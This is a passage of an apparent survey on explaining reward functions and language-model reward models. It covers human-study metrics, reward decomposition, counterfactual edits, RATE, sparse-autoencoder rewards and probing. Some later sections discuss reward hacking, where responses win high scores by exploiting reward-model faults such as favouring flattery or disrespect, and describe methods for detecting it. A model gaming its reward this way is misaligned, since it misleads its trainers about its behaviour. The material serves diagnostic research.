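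Ana's demonstration score is 0.75, which seems high for choosing the worse of two routes. The formula can also give absurd results when returns are negative. Both routes deliver the parcel, so removing the 10 points for delivery doesn't change which is better. But the returns become −7 and −6, and Ana's score rises to 1.17, above Ben's perfect 1. A later version of the measure fixes this by dividing by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which gives Ana 0 and Ben 1 with or without the delivery points.

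The later version also ignores potential shaping if every demonstration starts in the same state and the potential is 0 at the end. It therefore tests whether people understand the reward function's incentives, while the feature score tests whether they understand its values. Sanneman and Shah also propose adding the four scores together. The sum can hide the difference between Ana, whose feature and revised demonstration scores add up to 1.00, and Ben, whose two scores add up to 1.17.

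### Explaining by features or by behaviour

Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of reward functions similarly. Feature-space explanations present features and weights. They may show the whole function, only some of the features, or broader concepts that combine several features. Policy-space explanations show behaviour. They may show the best and worst trajectories, the agent's actions in states where a wrong choice would have serious consequences, or how much of each type of reward the agent expects from an action.

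Someone who reads the delivery robot's reward formula still has to compare the routes, and someone who watches the robot take the dry route has to guess why. Sanneman and Shah expected feature-space explanations, such as the formula, to work better in simple environments with a few readable features, and policy-space explanations, such as watching the robot, to work better in complicated ones.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four measures of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated scores, found two components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about behaviour. This suggests that a person can agree with the agent in one of these ways but not the other.

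### Understanding and mental workload

Sanneman's other experiments suggested that more direct and complete information about a reward function also increases people's mental workload. Explanations that grouped features were a promising compromise, if the groups suited the task and the user.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, model this trade-off with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a prediction. The method sorts the inputs X into groups Z so as to maximise

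I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

Y is the reward, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The first term is how much information the groups give about the reward. The second is the complexity of the explanation, and β sets how heavily to penalise it. For example, if all inputs are equally likely, sorting them into four equal groups has a complexity of 2 bits, and sorting them into eight equal groups has a complexity of 3 bits. Putting them all in one group has a complexity of 0 bits but gives no information about the reward.

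The researchers tested the model with a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. They then ranked features by importance, planned the best route from a start to a goal, and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. In a second experiment, collecting coloured samples earned rewards that depended on the amount of blue.

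To vary the quality of an explanation separately from its complexity, the researchers made some maps that grouped squares by position instead of reward. They measured quality by distortion, the mean squared error in predicting rewards from the groups. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants. The table gives rank correlations, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
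|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing gradually | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Grid, random | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Colours, changing gradually | −0.47* | Weak | 0.24 |
| Colours, with abrupt changes | −0.40* | Weak | 0.18 |

Lower distortion was associated with better feature rankings in every case, but with better demonstrations only in the grids. In the colour experiment, some people found the best path by guessing. Participants also had to apply a map of colours to a separate grid of samples, whereas in the first experiment the map covered the grid they were planning in. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step may have weakened the results, and they stress that designers need to think carefully about how to display such explanations.

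The evidence on workload is weaker, since only one of the four correlations is significant. But when the researchers combined the results within each experiment and allowed for differences between people, workload rose with complexity in both experiments. In the grids, the fitted line gives a workload of about 80 points for a map with a single region and 147 for one with 2 bits of complexity.

Distortion measures errors in the reward function's values, so it has the same weakness as ordinary fidelity scores. The surrogate that added 0.01 to almost every step had hardly any distortion but favoured never finishing the task. A developer who uses the information bottleneck to simplify a reward function should therefore also check which behaviour the simplified version favours.

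### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave people the simpler task of identifying which of four goals an agent was pursuing. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different reward functions. One agent got a reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to lose lives quickly.

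Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Every game screen appeared with explanations of all four agents, so participants could not work out the answer from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first overall and then by how confident people were. The middle columns group the two highest confidence levels together and the two lowest together. The last column gives people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they understood the explanation.

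| Explanation | All answers | Confident | Unconfident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

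The video was the only explanation that helped people do clearly better than guessing for every goal. With the chart of expected rewards, accuracy reached 50.5% for the agent that was losing lives, but only because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other goals, accuracy was close to chance, even though the chart gave people direct information about the reward. To use it, they would have had to work out which goal produces rewards of that size and frequency.

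Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the description of the next action, people were confident in 220 of 400 answers but got only 28% of those right. They also rated their understanding of the description almost as highly as their understanding of the video, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the description. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on such ratings to judge whether an explanation works. Hase and Bansal also found in their simulatability experiment that ratings predicted accuracy poorly.

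The test is a limited measure of whether people understand a reward function. Participants chose a goal from a list, so they never had to come up with one themselves. The explanations described trained agents that sometimes pursued their goals poorly, so a wrong answer could reflect a faulty agent. Some participants also said the survey or the explanations were confusing.

### Reward decomposition

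Knowing an agent's next action reveals little about what the agent gains from it. Reward decomposition provides this information by splitting the expected return of each action into types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each term on the right covers one type of reward. For example, a driving agent might expect the following returns:

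| Action | High speed | Changing lanes | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Stay in lane | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The agent moves right because it gains 4 from the right-hand lane and 1 from changing lanes, and loses only 3 from lower speed. Potential shaping would not change the difference of 2 between the actions. But the table doesn't show the weights in the reward function. The 5 for the right-hand lane could come from one large reward or many small ones, so someone asked to rank the weights could easily get them wrong.

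Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward decomposition, which gives the agent's reasons for an action, with their method, COViz, which shows the consequences. At a chosen moment, COViz shows what happens over the next seven steps after the agent's preferred action, beside what would have happened after its second choice.

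Amitai and colleagues trained driving agents that placed different values on speed, changing lanes and the right-hand lane, and asked people to rank each agent's preferences. In both studies, people who saw the two explanations together did better than people who saw either alone. They also cite a strategy game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which people needed both reward bars and heat maps to do significantly better than people without explanations. These results favour combining explanations that answer different questions, though each addition gives people more to read.

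Reward decomposition needs a reward function with separate, meaningful parts. A neural network trained on preferences usually outputs a single number, so a developer would have to build the parts in before training.

### Choosing between reward functions

Understanding an agent doesn't always help people make decisions about it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber and colleagues showed people altered game images that would have led an agent to act differently. The images helped people understand the agents' strategies but did not help them choose a suitable agent for a given task.

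Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tried to help people choose between reward functions directly. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function and discount produce:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential shaping doesn't affect the result if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

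In the driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks higher than staying parked under this function. Most people would rather stay parked. The function's ranking and people's ranking agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

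The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in a small game where an agent must find food and water. The practitioners chose one reward function from each pair, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen function performed better.

| Information shown | Success rate | Workload (1 to 7) |
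|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| The same, with a plot comparing the rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The practitioners in the first row saw the complete reward functions, which is the most direct explanation possible, but their success rate was only 15 percentage points above chance. One said it was hard to look at a reward function and guess what would happen.

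The coefficient helped participants choose a reward function, but it measures agreement with a person's rankings and does not explain the function. A practitioner could pick the function with the higher coefficient without reading either function. Most participants said the coefficient, with or without the plot, had improved their understanding, but the study didn't test whether it had. The plot is closer to an explanation because it shows which trajectories the reward function ranks differently from the expert.

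The success rates may also be too high. The "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that determined success, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead designers if the person's stated preferences are wrong.

### Explanations that help people correct a reward

A person who finds a fault in an explanation could use that fault to correct the reward function. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own. They are consistent with a reward for stopping for people or dogs, but also with one for stopping only when a person and a dog are together.

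Their method shows a tester the reward for a recorded situation and an attribution for each feature. If the tester rejects the explanation, the program shows an explanation of another reward function that fits the recordings, and the tester picks the better of the two. The program updates its reward function and repeats the process until the tester accepts every explanation. A tester can notice the fault from an attribution that gives dogs little weight, even though the recordings never show a dog alone.

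If the reward is a weighted sum and the explanations point in random directions, each comparison eliminates half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven comparisons would be enough to eliminate 99% of them. In simulations, where explanations are not random, accuracy stopped improving after 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

The type of explanation made a large difference. Heat maps based on the absolute size of the gradient show that dogs matter, but not whether the car should stop for them or seek them out. For a reward with five features, up to 32 functions can have the same heat map. In the dog-walking simulation, feedback on these maps led to an average penalty of 15.6, compared with 4.2 without feedback. Feedback on ordinary gradients, which keep the sign, led to a penalty of 2.0, about the lowest possible. Feedback on an incomplete explanation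 can therefore make a reward function worse, even when the feedback is correct.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested explanations with human teachers. A robot carrying a mug looks for a feature that varies widely between demonstrations, such as the distance to a laptop. It then says it is unsure how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations. The explanation describes a gap in the learned reward function rather than the whole function.

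Twelve people taught a real robot in three conditions: with such an explanation, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and with no guidance. The learned reward improved by 0.021 with explanations, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. It got worse by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance.

Most of this advantage depended on how the learning algorithm used the demonstrations. The researchers assumed that people would focus on the feature named in an explanation, so the algorithm gave that feature more weight. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse by 0.017 in the explanation condition too. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The main benefit may therefore have come from giving more weight to the feature people were focusing on, rather than from better demonstrations.

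People who received explanations usually said they had concentrated on the feature the explanation named, while those who had only watched the robot often misidentified its problem. Explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, and as many people preferred watching the robot as preferred the explanation.

In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers had the robot ask people to choose between two trajectories instead of giving demonstrations. Explanations of what the robot was unsure about improved the learned reward, lowered workload and made the questions easier to answer. This experiment also had 12 participants. The explanations in both studies always named the right feature, but a real robot could name the wrong one.

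Explanations can also focus people's attention too narrowly. In simulations where the robot was uncertain about only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later declined as people kept answering with only that feature in mind, which gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the experiment was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

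### Understanding and approval

Sanneman and colleagues point out that a person's feature ranking can represent either what they want the agent to value or what they think it values. The same formulas can compare either ranking with the reward function, but the first comparison measures whether the function suits the person, while the second measures whether the person understands it.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward function ignores puddles, and Ana wants her parcels dry. If a researcher asks which route the robot should take, she picks the dry one, but if the researcher asks which route gets the most reward, the correct answer is the short one through the puddles. Ana can know this and still reject the reward function. If she chose the dry route when asked a vague question such as "Which route is best?", the researcher could not tell whether she had misunderstood the function or disagreed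 with it.

A good explanation of a bad reward function should lower people's approval of it. To test this, researchers could explain both sound and faulty reward functions and report approval of each kind separately. For example, suppose 90% of people approve of both kinds beforehand. An explanation method that leaves approval of the sound functions at 88% and lowers approval of the faulty ones to 30% has helped people tell them apart. A method that raises both to 98% would score higher on average approval, but it has only made people less critical.

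People can also reject a sound reward function because they understand the values it assigns but not the behaviour it encourages. In the earlier example of three states in a line, the shaped reward for reaching the goal was −4, and someone who saw only this number would have good reason to object. Before asking for approval, researchers would need to show that the function still favours walking straight to the goal.

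## Explaining the reward models that train language models

Most of the reward functions discussed so far either had a few features that people could name or belonged to a small game. A reward model for a chatbot is itself a large language model, and it has to score any response to any prompt. Researchers can't list its features and ask people to rank them, so they mostly alter the responses and record how the scores change.

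### From comparisons to a score

A developer usually starts with a trained language model and swaps its last layer. The old layer gave a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new one gives a single number. As Huo, Wang and colleagues explain in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), the network turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers h, its internal representation of the text. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

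r(x, y) = h · w

For each comparison between two responses to the same prompt, training adjusts the network and the weights w to reduce

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is a shorter form of the Bradley–Terry formula.

As before, adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. That number, c(x), can vary from prompt to prompt, so training doesn't determine whether a good answer about cooking should score higher than a good answer about tax.

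The added number makes no difference to a language model trained on the scores either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that such training approximates:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

π₀ is the language model before this training, and π is the model after it. β sets how much the reward counts against staying close to π₀, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, which cancels. This is a one-step case of potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state.

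### Attributing a single score

Suppose one reward model gives two responses 7.0 and 6.2, and another gives them −3.0 and −3.8. Both models predict that 69% of people would prefer the first response, and both would affect the choice between the two responses equally in training. Yet an attribution of the first response's score, measured from zero, divides 7 points in one case and −3 in the other. Real scores vary even more. Across the ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the average score for answers to one question ranged from −30.4 to 16.6.

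A reference removes the arbitrary term c(x) only if it keeps the prompt. If the reference is an empty text, without even the prompt, the shares still include c(x), and words in the prompt may get credit for it even though it has no effect on training. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes c(x), because both scores contain it.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) applies SHAP to a conversation in which a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred response suggests deep breaths and mindfulness, and the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. SHAP gave the word "alcohol" a value of +0.72 in the preferred response and +0.14 in the rejected one. Both responses and the prompt mention alcohol, so a reader needs to know which differences between the responses separated their scores. Either value alone might suggest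 that the model rewards talk of alcohol.

### Edits that flip the preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain how a reward model compares two responses instead of how it scores a single one. They have the language model GPT-4o edit the two responses along 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the text around them to make the higher-scoring response worse in that respect or the lower-scoring one better.

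An edit to a response is a counterfactual if it changes which of the two responses the reward model scores higher, and a semifactual if it does not. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the higher-scoring response vague lowered its score, but not below the other's. Editing it to encourage cheating reversed the order.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on three open reward models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, using 150 comparisons from each dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method reversed the model's preference both by editing the favoured response and, separately, by editing the rejected one. Polyjuice is an older program for generating altered texts.

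| Dataset | Edits by attribute | Random edits by GPT-4o | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 (longer responses) | 33% | 4% | – |

The other two methods rarely improved a rejected response enough to reverse the order, whereas Jiang and colleagues specifically request improvements in their instructions. The figures therefore measure how well the search works. The researchers confirmed the reversals by running the reward model on every edited text. But if an edit changed anything besides harmlessness, the reversal doesn't show that harmlessness mattered. For example, a response that GPT-4o has made less helpful may also be shorter.

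One result does bear on faithfulness. Only one of the three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness data. On that dataset, Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often edits to the favoured response reversed each model's preference. The ranking for the model trained on the data had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two rankings, which had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. The method thus picked up a difference in training that the researchers knew about.

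How often reversals occur also depends on how close the original scores were. If two responses are 0.1 apart, almost any edit will reverse their order, but even a large edit may not reverse responses that are 3 apart. On HelpSteer2, one reward model seemed more sensitive to every attribute, possibly only because its scores were closer together.

The individual edits can still reveal faults. In a comparison about betting on dog fights, the reward model correctly favoured a response that avoided the question. But that response's score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user or added incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespect in two reward models with 8 billion parameters.

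### Why rewriting twice removes a bias

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses edits that change more than they should. The goal is to measure the average effect of an attribute on the reward, with everything else about the response held fixed. Comparing existing responses with and without the attribute doesn't isolate this effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Rewriting each response once to change the attribute doesn't isolate it either if the rewriting program also fixes typos or changes the length.

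Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a polite tone and 0.01 points for each word, so the true effect of politeness is 1. The rewriting program changes the tone as instructed but always returns 150 words.

| Version | Tone | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Polite | 100 | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Rude | 150 | 1.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Polite | 150 | 2.5 |

The original's reward minus the first rewrite's is 0.5, because the 50 extra words offset half the effect. The second rewrite's reward minus the first's is the correct 1.0, because both rewrites have the extra words. RATE averages this second difference over many responses. For responses that were originally rude, it subtracts in the opposite order.

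If half of the originals were rude and all had 100 words, a single rewrite would also be right on average, because the rude originals would give 1.5. The error returns when the attribute correlates with something the program changes, or when one tone is more common than the other.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right average under two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This would fail if the program returned 150 words for polite versions and 120 for rude ones, and RATE would then give 1.3. Second, the unwanted changes add to the reward separately from the attribute. This would fail if the reward model counted words only in polite responses, and RATE would then measure the effect of politeness at 150 words, which is larger than the effect at 100.

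The researchers tested RATE on an effect they knew should be about zero, that of beginning a film review with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and its second, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the misspelt review with its first rewrite would therefore suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from the other two methods moved away from zero.

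On leading open reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless finds that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models. Both could be right about the models they tested, so developers would have to measure how length affects the rewards from the model they use.

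RATE describes an average, so it can't explain why one response scored higher than another. It also measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a sensitivity in the reward model carries over to a language model trained with it.

### Every possible one-word answer

When responses are short enough, researchers can score every possible one instead of sampling or rewriting responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This took about 256,000 scores for each reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for each one built on Meta's Llama 3. Each resulting list is completely faithful to the reward model's scores, but only for one-token answers to that question.

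It is less clear what the list shows about longer answers or other questions. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking did not simply reverse. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well for both questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with visitors to a website who choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, while pairs of reward models averaged 0.55. "Universe" ranked first for the visitors but 320th on average for the models. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st for the models, out of more than 7,000 items. The researchers suggest that names of minority groups appear too often in the rejected responses of harmlessness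 data, though they did not test this. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample.

One developer had built two reward models of this kind, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama model gave its highest to "freedom". In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues investigated this difference with 54 questions and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Reward models based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical preference data, and the difference remained. It was already present in the original language models, before any preference training. This experiment is stronger evidence about the source of a score than a token list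 alone, because it changed the suspected cause, the starting model, and kept the data the same.

The researchers expect a tuned language model to reflect the highest-scoring tokens most, but the formula for π shows that this need not happen. With β = 1, a score advantage of 5 points multiplies the odds of a word by about 148. If the original language model gave the higher-scoring word a probability of one in a million and the other word one in ten, the higher-scoring word would still be almost 700 times less likely after tuning. The 2025 paper accordingly leaves open how the reward models' preferences would interact with the original model during training.

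### Reward models with readable parts

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the explanation into the model. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activity in a middle layer of a language model, then discard the later layers. The reward is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

r(x, y) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i, which is zero for most features, and wᵢ is its learned weight. The contributions add up exactly to the reward. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in reward is the sum over features of wᵢ times the difference in zᵢ, so a feature that is equally active in both cancels out.

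The arithmetic is therefore faithful by construction, but the feature names may not be accurate, because GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages on which each feature was active. It called one feature "ethical considerations". Two of the three passages shown for that feature, about private information and respect, fit the name, but the third is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A reader who saw this feature in an explanation might conclude that the model had rewarded ethical reasoning when it had rewarded a polite closing line.

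Zhang and colleagues tested one feature by intervention. They found the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset, changed its weight, and scored responses from another dataset. The scores of good responses to safety questions rose clearly, while the other scores hardly moved. Changing a feature's weight in a sum can affect only the scores of texts on which that feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows that this feature is active on the right texts. It doesn't check the names of the thousands of other features, or show how the first half of the language model computes the features.

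Making the largest version readable did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while the best of the other models compared scored 72.5. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

Oprea and Bâra instead add four features with obvious meanings to an ordinary reward model: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it refuses the request. They evaluate the models with ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

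| Version of their best model | ROC-AUC | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

The table shows that the features help predict people's choices. The whole score still isn't readable, because a neural network also scores the text and the formula lets the text and the features interact. The toxicity feature could have a small weight even if the network penalises toxic wording elsewhere in the score.

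For text, Oprea and Bâra rely on SHAP and LIME, and infer from the highlighted words that the model rewards supportive framing. That is plausible for the conversation about alcohol but less clear for their second example, in which a user wants to play a prank on a classmate. The favoured response suggests tricking a gullible person out of a wallet or phone, and the other suggests putting dog mess in a locker. The word "gullible" in the favoured response has the largest negative LIME weight. Oprea and Bâra say the model chose that response because the other is more openly offensive, but a reader would not have reached that conclusion from the weights alone. They could have tested this explanation by replacing the offensive words and scoring the response again.

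### Represented or used?

Huo and colleagues test whether a reward model's internal representation contains information about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In their benchmark, MRMBench, they freeze the reward model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each quality from that representation. In the easier version, each quality has two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless".

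A baseline built on the chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%, and a reward model trained from the same model on a large set of preferences averaged 79.6%. The gain was largest for harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%, and was only two percentage points for complexity. No reward model ranked near the top for all six qualities.

A good probe result doesn't show that a quality affects the reward. Suppose the representation h has two entries, one for correctness and one for length, and the reward weights are w = (0, 1). A probe could read correctness perfectly, yet the reward would depend only on length. To find out what the reward model uses, researchers have to change the representation or compare it with w. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for this. It breaks scores down along the direction of w and can copy internal activity from one run into another. Fein and colleagues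 intervene on the model's internals and report that this reduces simple biases without making the rewards worse.

Huo and colleagues also propose a way to explain individual scores. They group the representations of labelled responses into clusters for each quality, and treat a new response's distance from a cluster as a sign of how much the reward depends on that quality. For example, a response to a question about making a pipe bomb lies near the harmlessness clusters. The distances show which labelled responses the new one resembles, but the same objection applies, since the reward might not depend on whatever makes them similar.

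The distances are more convincing as a warning that a response is unfamiliar. When the researchers trained a language model, they skipped responses far from every cluster. The trained model's answers beat those of the untuned model 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when the researchers skipped the same number of responses at random. The method therefore seems to identify unreliable scores, whether or not it explains the reliable ones.

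### Explanations in free text

A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to read two scored responses and list specific behaviours that might explain the difference. They then test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. They use the behaviours that pass both tests as preferred examples in a further round of training.

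| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests, reward model FsfairX | Passed both tests, reward model Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 21% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% |
| RewardExplainer before the further training | 32% | 27% |
| RewardExplainer after it | 48% | 41% |

If edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of behaviours would pass both tests, so the improvement is substantial. But more than half of the final explanations still failed at least one test. The further training also rewarded passing the same kind of test, which gives RewardExplainer an advantage over the other methods.

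Requiring both tests partly protects against the rewriting errors that RATE corrects. Suppose every rewrite adds 0.5 points by tidying the text. A behaviour with no effect would pass the first test but fail the second, because removing it would also raise the score. But a behaviour that really adds 0.3 points would also fail the second test, because removing it would raise the score by 0.2 instead of lowering it. Rewriting twice would recover the 0.3-point effect.

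He et al. used the explanations to look for behaviours that raised the score without improving the response. They added these behaviours to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep scoring the preferred responses higher. The retrained model largely kept its general ability and did better on separate benchmarks of reward hacking, in which responses get high scores by exploiting the reward model's faults. The explanations therefore helped identify real faults in the reward model. A further experiment would be needed to measure how much those faults affect a language model trained on the reward model's scores.

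Researchers have given less attention to whether explanations help people understand reward models than to the other criteria. Jiang, Reber, Zhang, Huo, Oprea and their colleagues did not ask people to predict scores from the explanations in their experiments. The token study compared people's values with the models' but did not test whether the lists helped anyone. Researchers could test simulatability by asking people to predict which of two new responses the reward model scores higher.

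### What training on the reward produces

An explanation can predict scores on ordinary responses and still fail to predict the result of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy on held-out comparisons. Training pushes the language model toward responses with high scores, including unusual ones that the comparisons never covered. A test of an explanation should therefore include responses from a language model already trained on the reward.

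Of the methods above, MRMBench has the most direct evidence about trained models. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of data and two starting models, then used each one to tune the same language model. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated with the tuned model's win rate at above 0.8. With ten points, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. More data may also have improved the reward models in every respect, so the result doesn't show that the harmlessness probe predicts harmlessness in particular. A better test would use reward models that differ in which qualities they do well on.

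*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) studies prompts in which demographic information, such as a user's group, is irrelevant to the task and so should not affect the response. Ordinary training on the reward made the language model more helpful but also made its responses depend more on this information. The paper attributes the increase partly to a fault in the reward model, which reacts to demographic cues in the prompt.

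By the formula for π, a cue that raised every response's score by the same amount would cancel out, so the harmful cues must change which responses score higher. A developer who checked only each group's average score could miss these cues or raise a false alarm. Comparing the same pair of responses under both versions of the prompt would be a better check. The paper's remedy also compares responses under the same prompt. It reduced the dependence on demographic information and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, which supports the diagnosis. A developer could have run the check on the reward model before training to get a warning of the problem, but not an estimate of its size.

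*IR³* (2026) compares a language model's responses before and after training, reconstructs a reward function that would account for the change, and scores how much each feature contributes to reward hacking. The reconstructed reward could be used to check explanations of the original reward model. For example, if RATE finds a large effect of flattery but the reconstructed reward gives flattery no weight, either one of the methods is wrong or training never exploited that preference. Counting flattering responses before and after training would help determine which.
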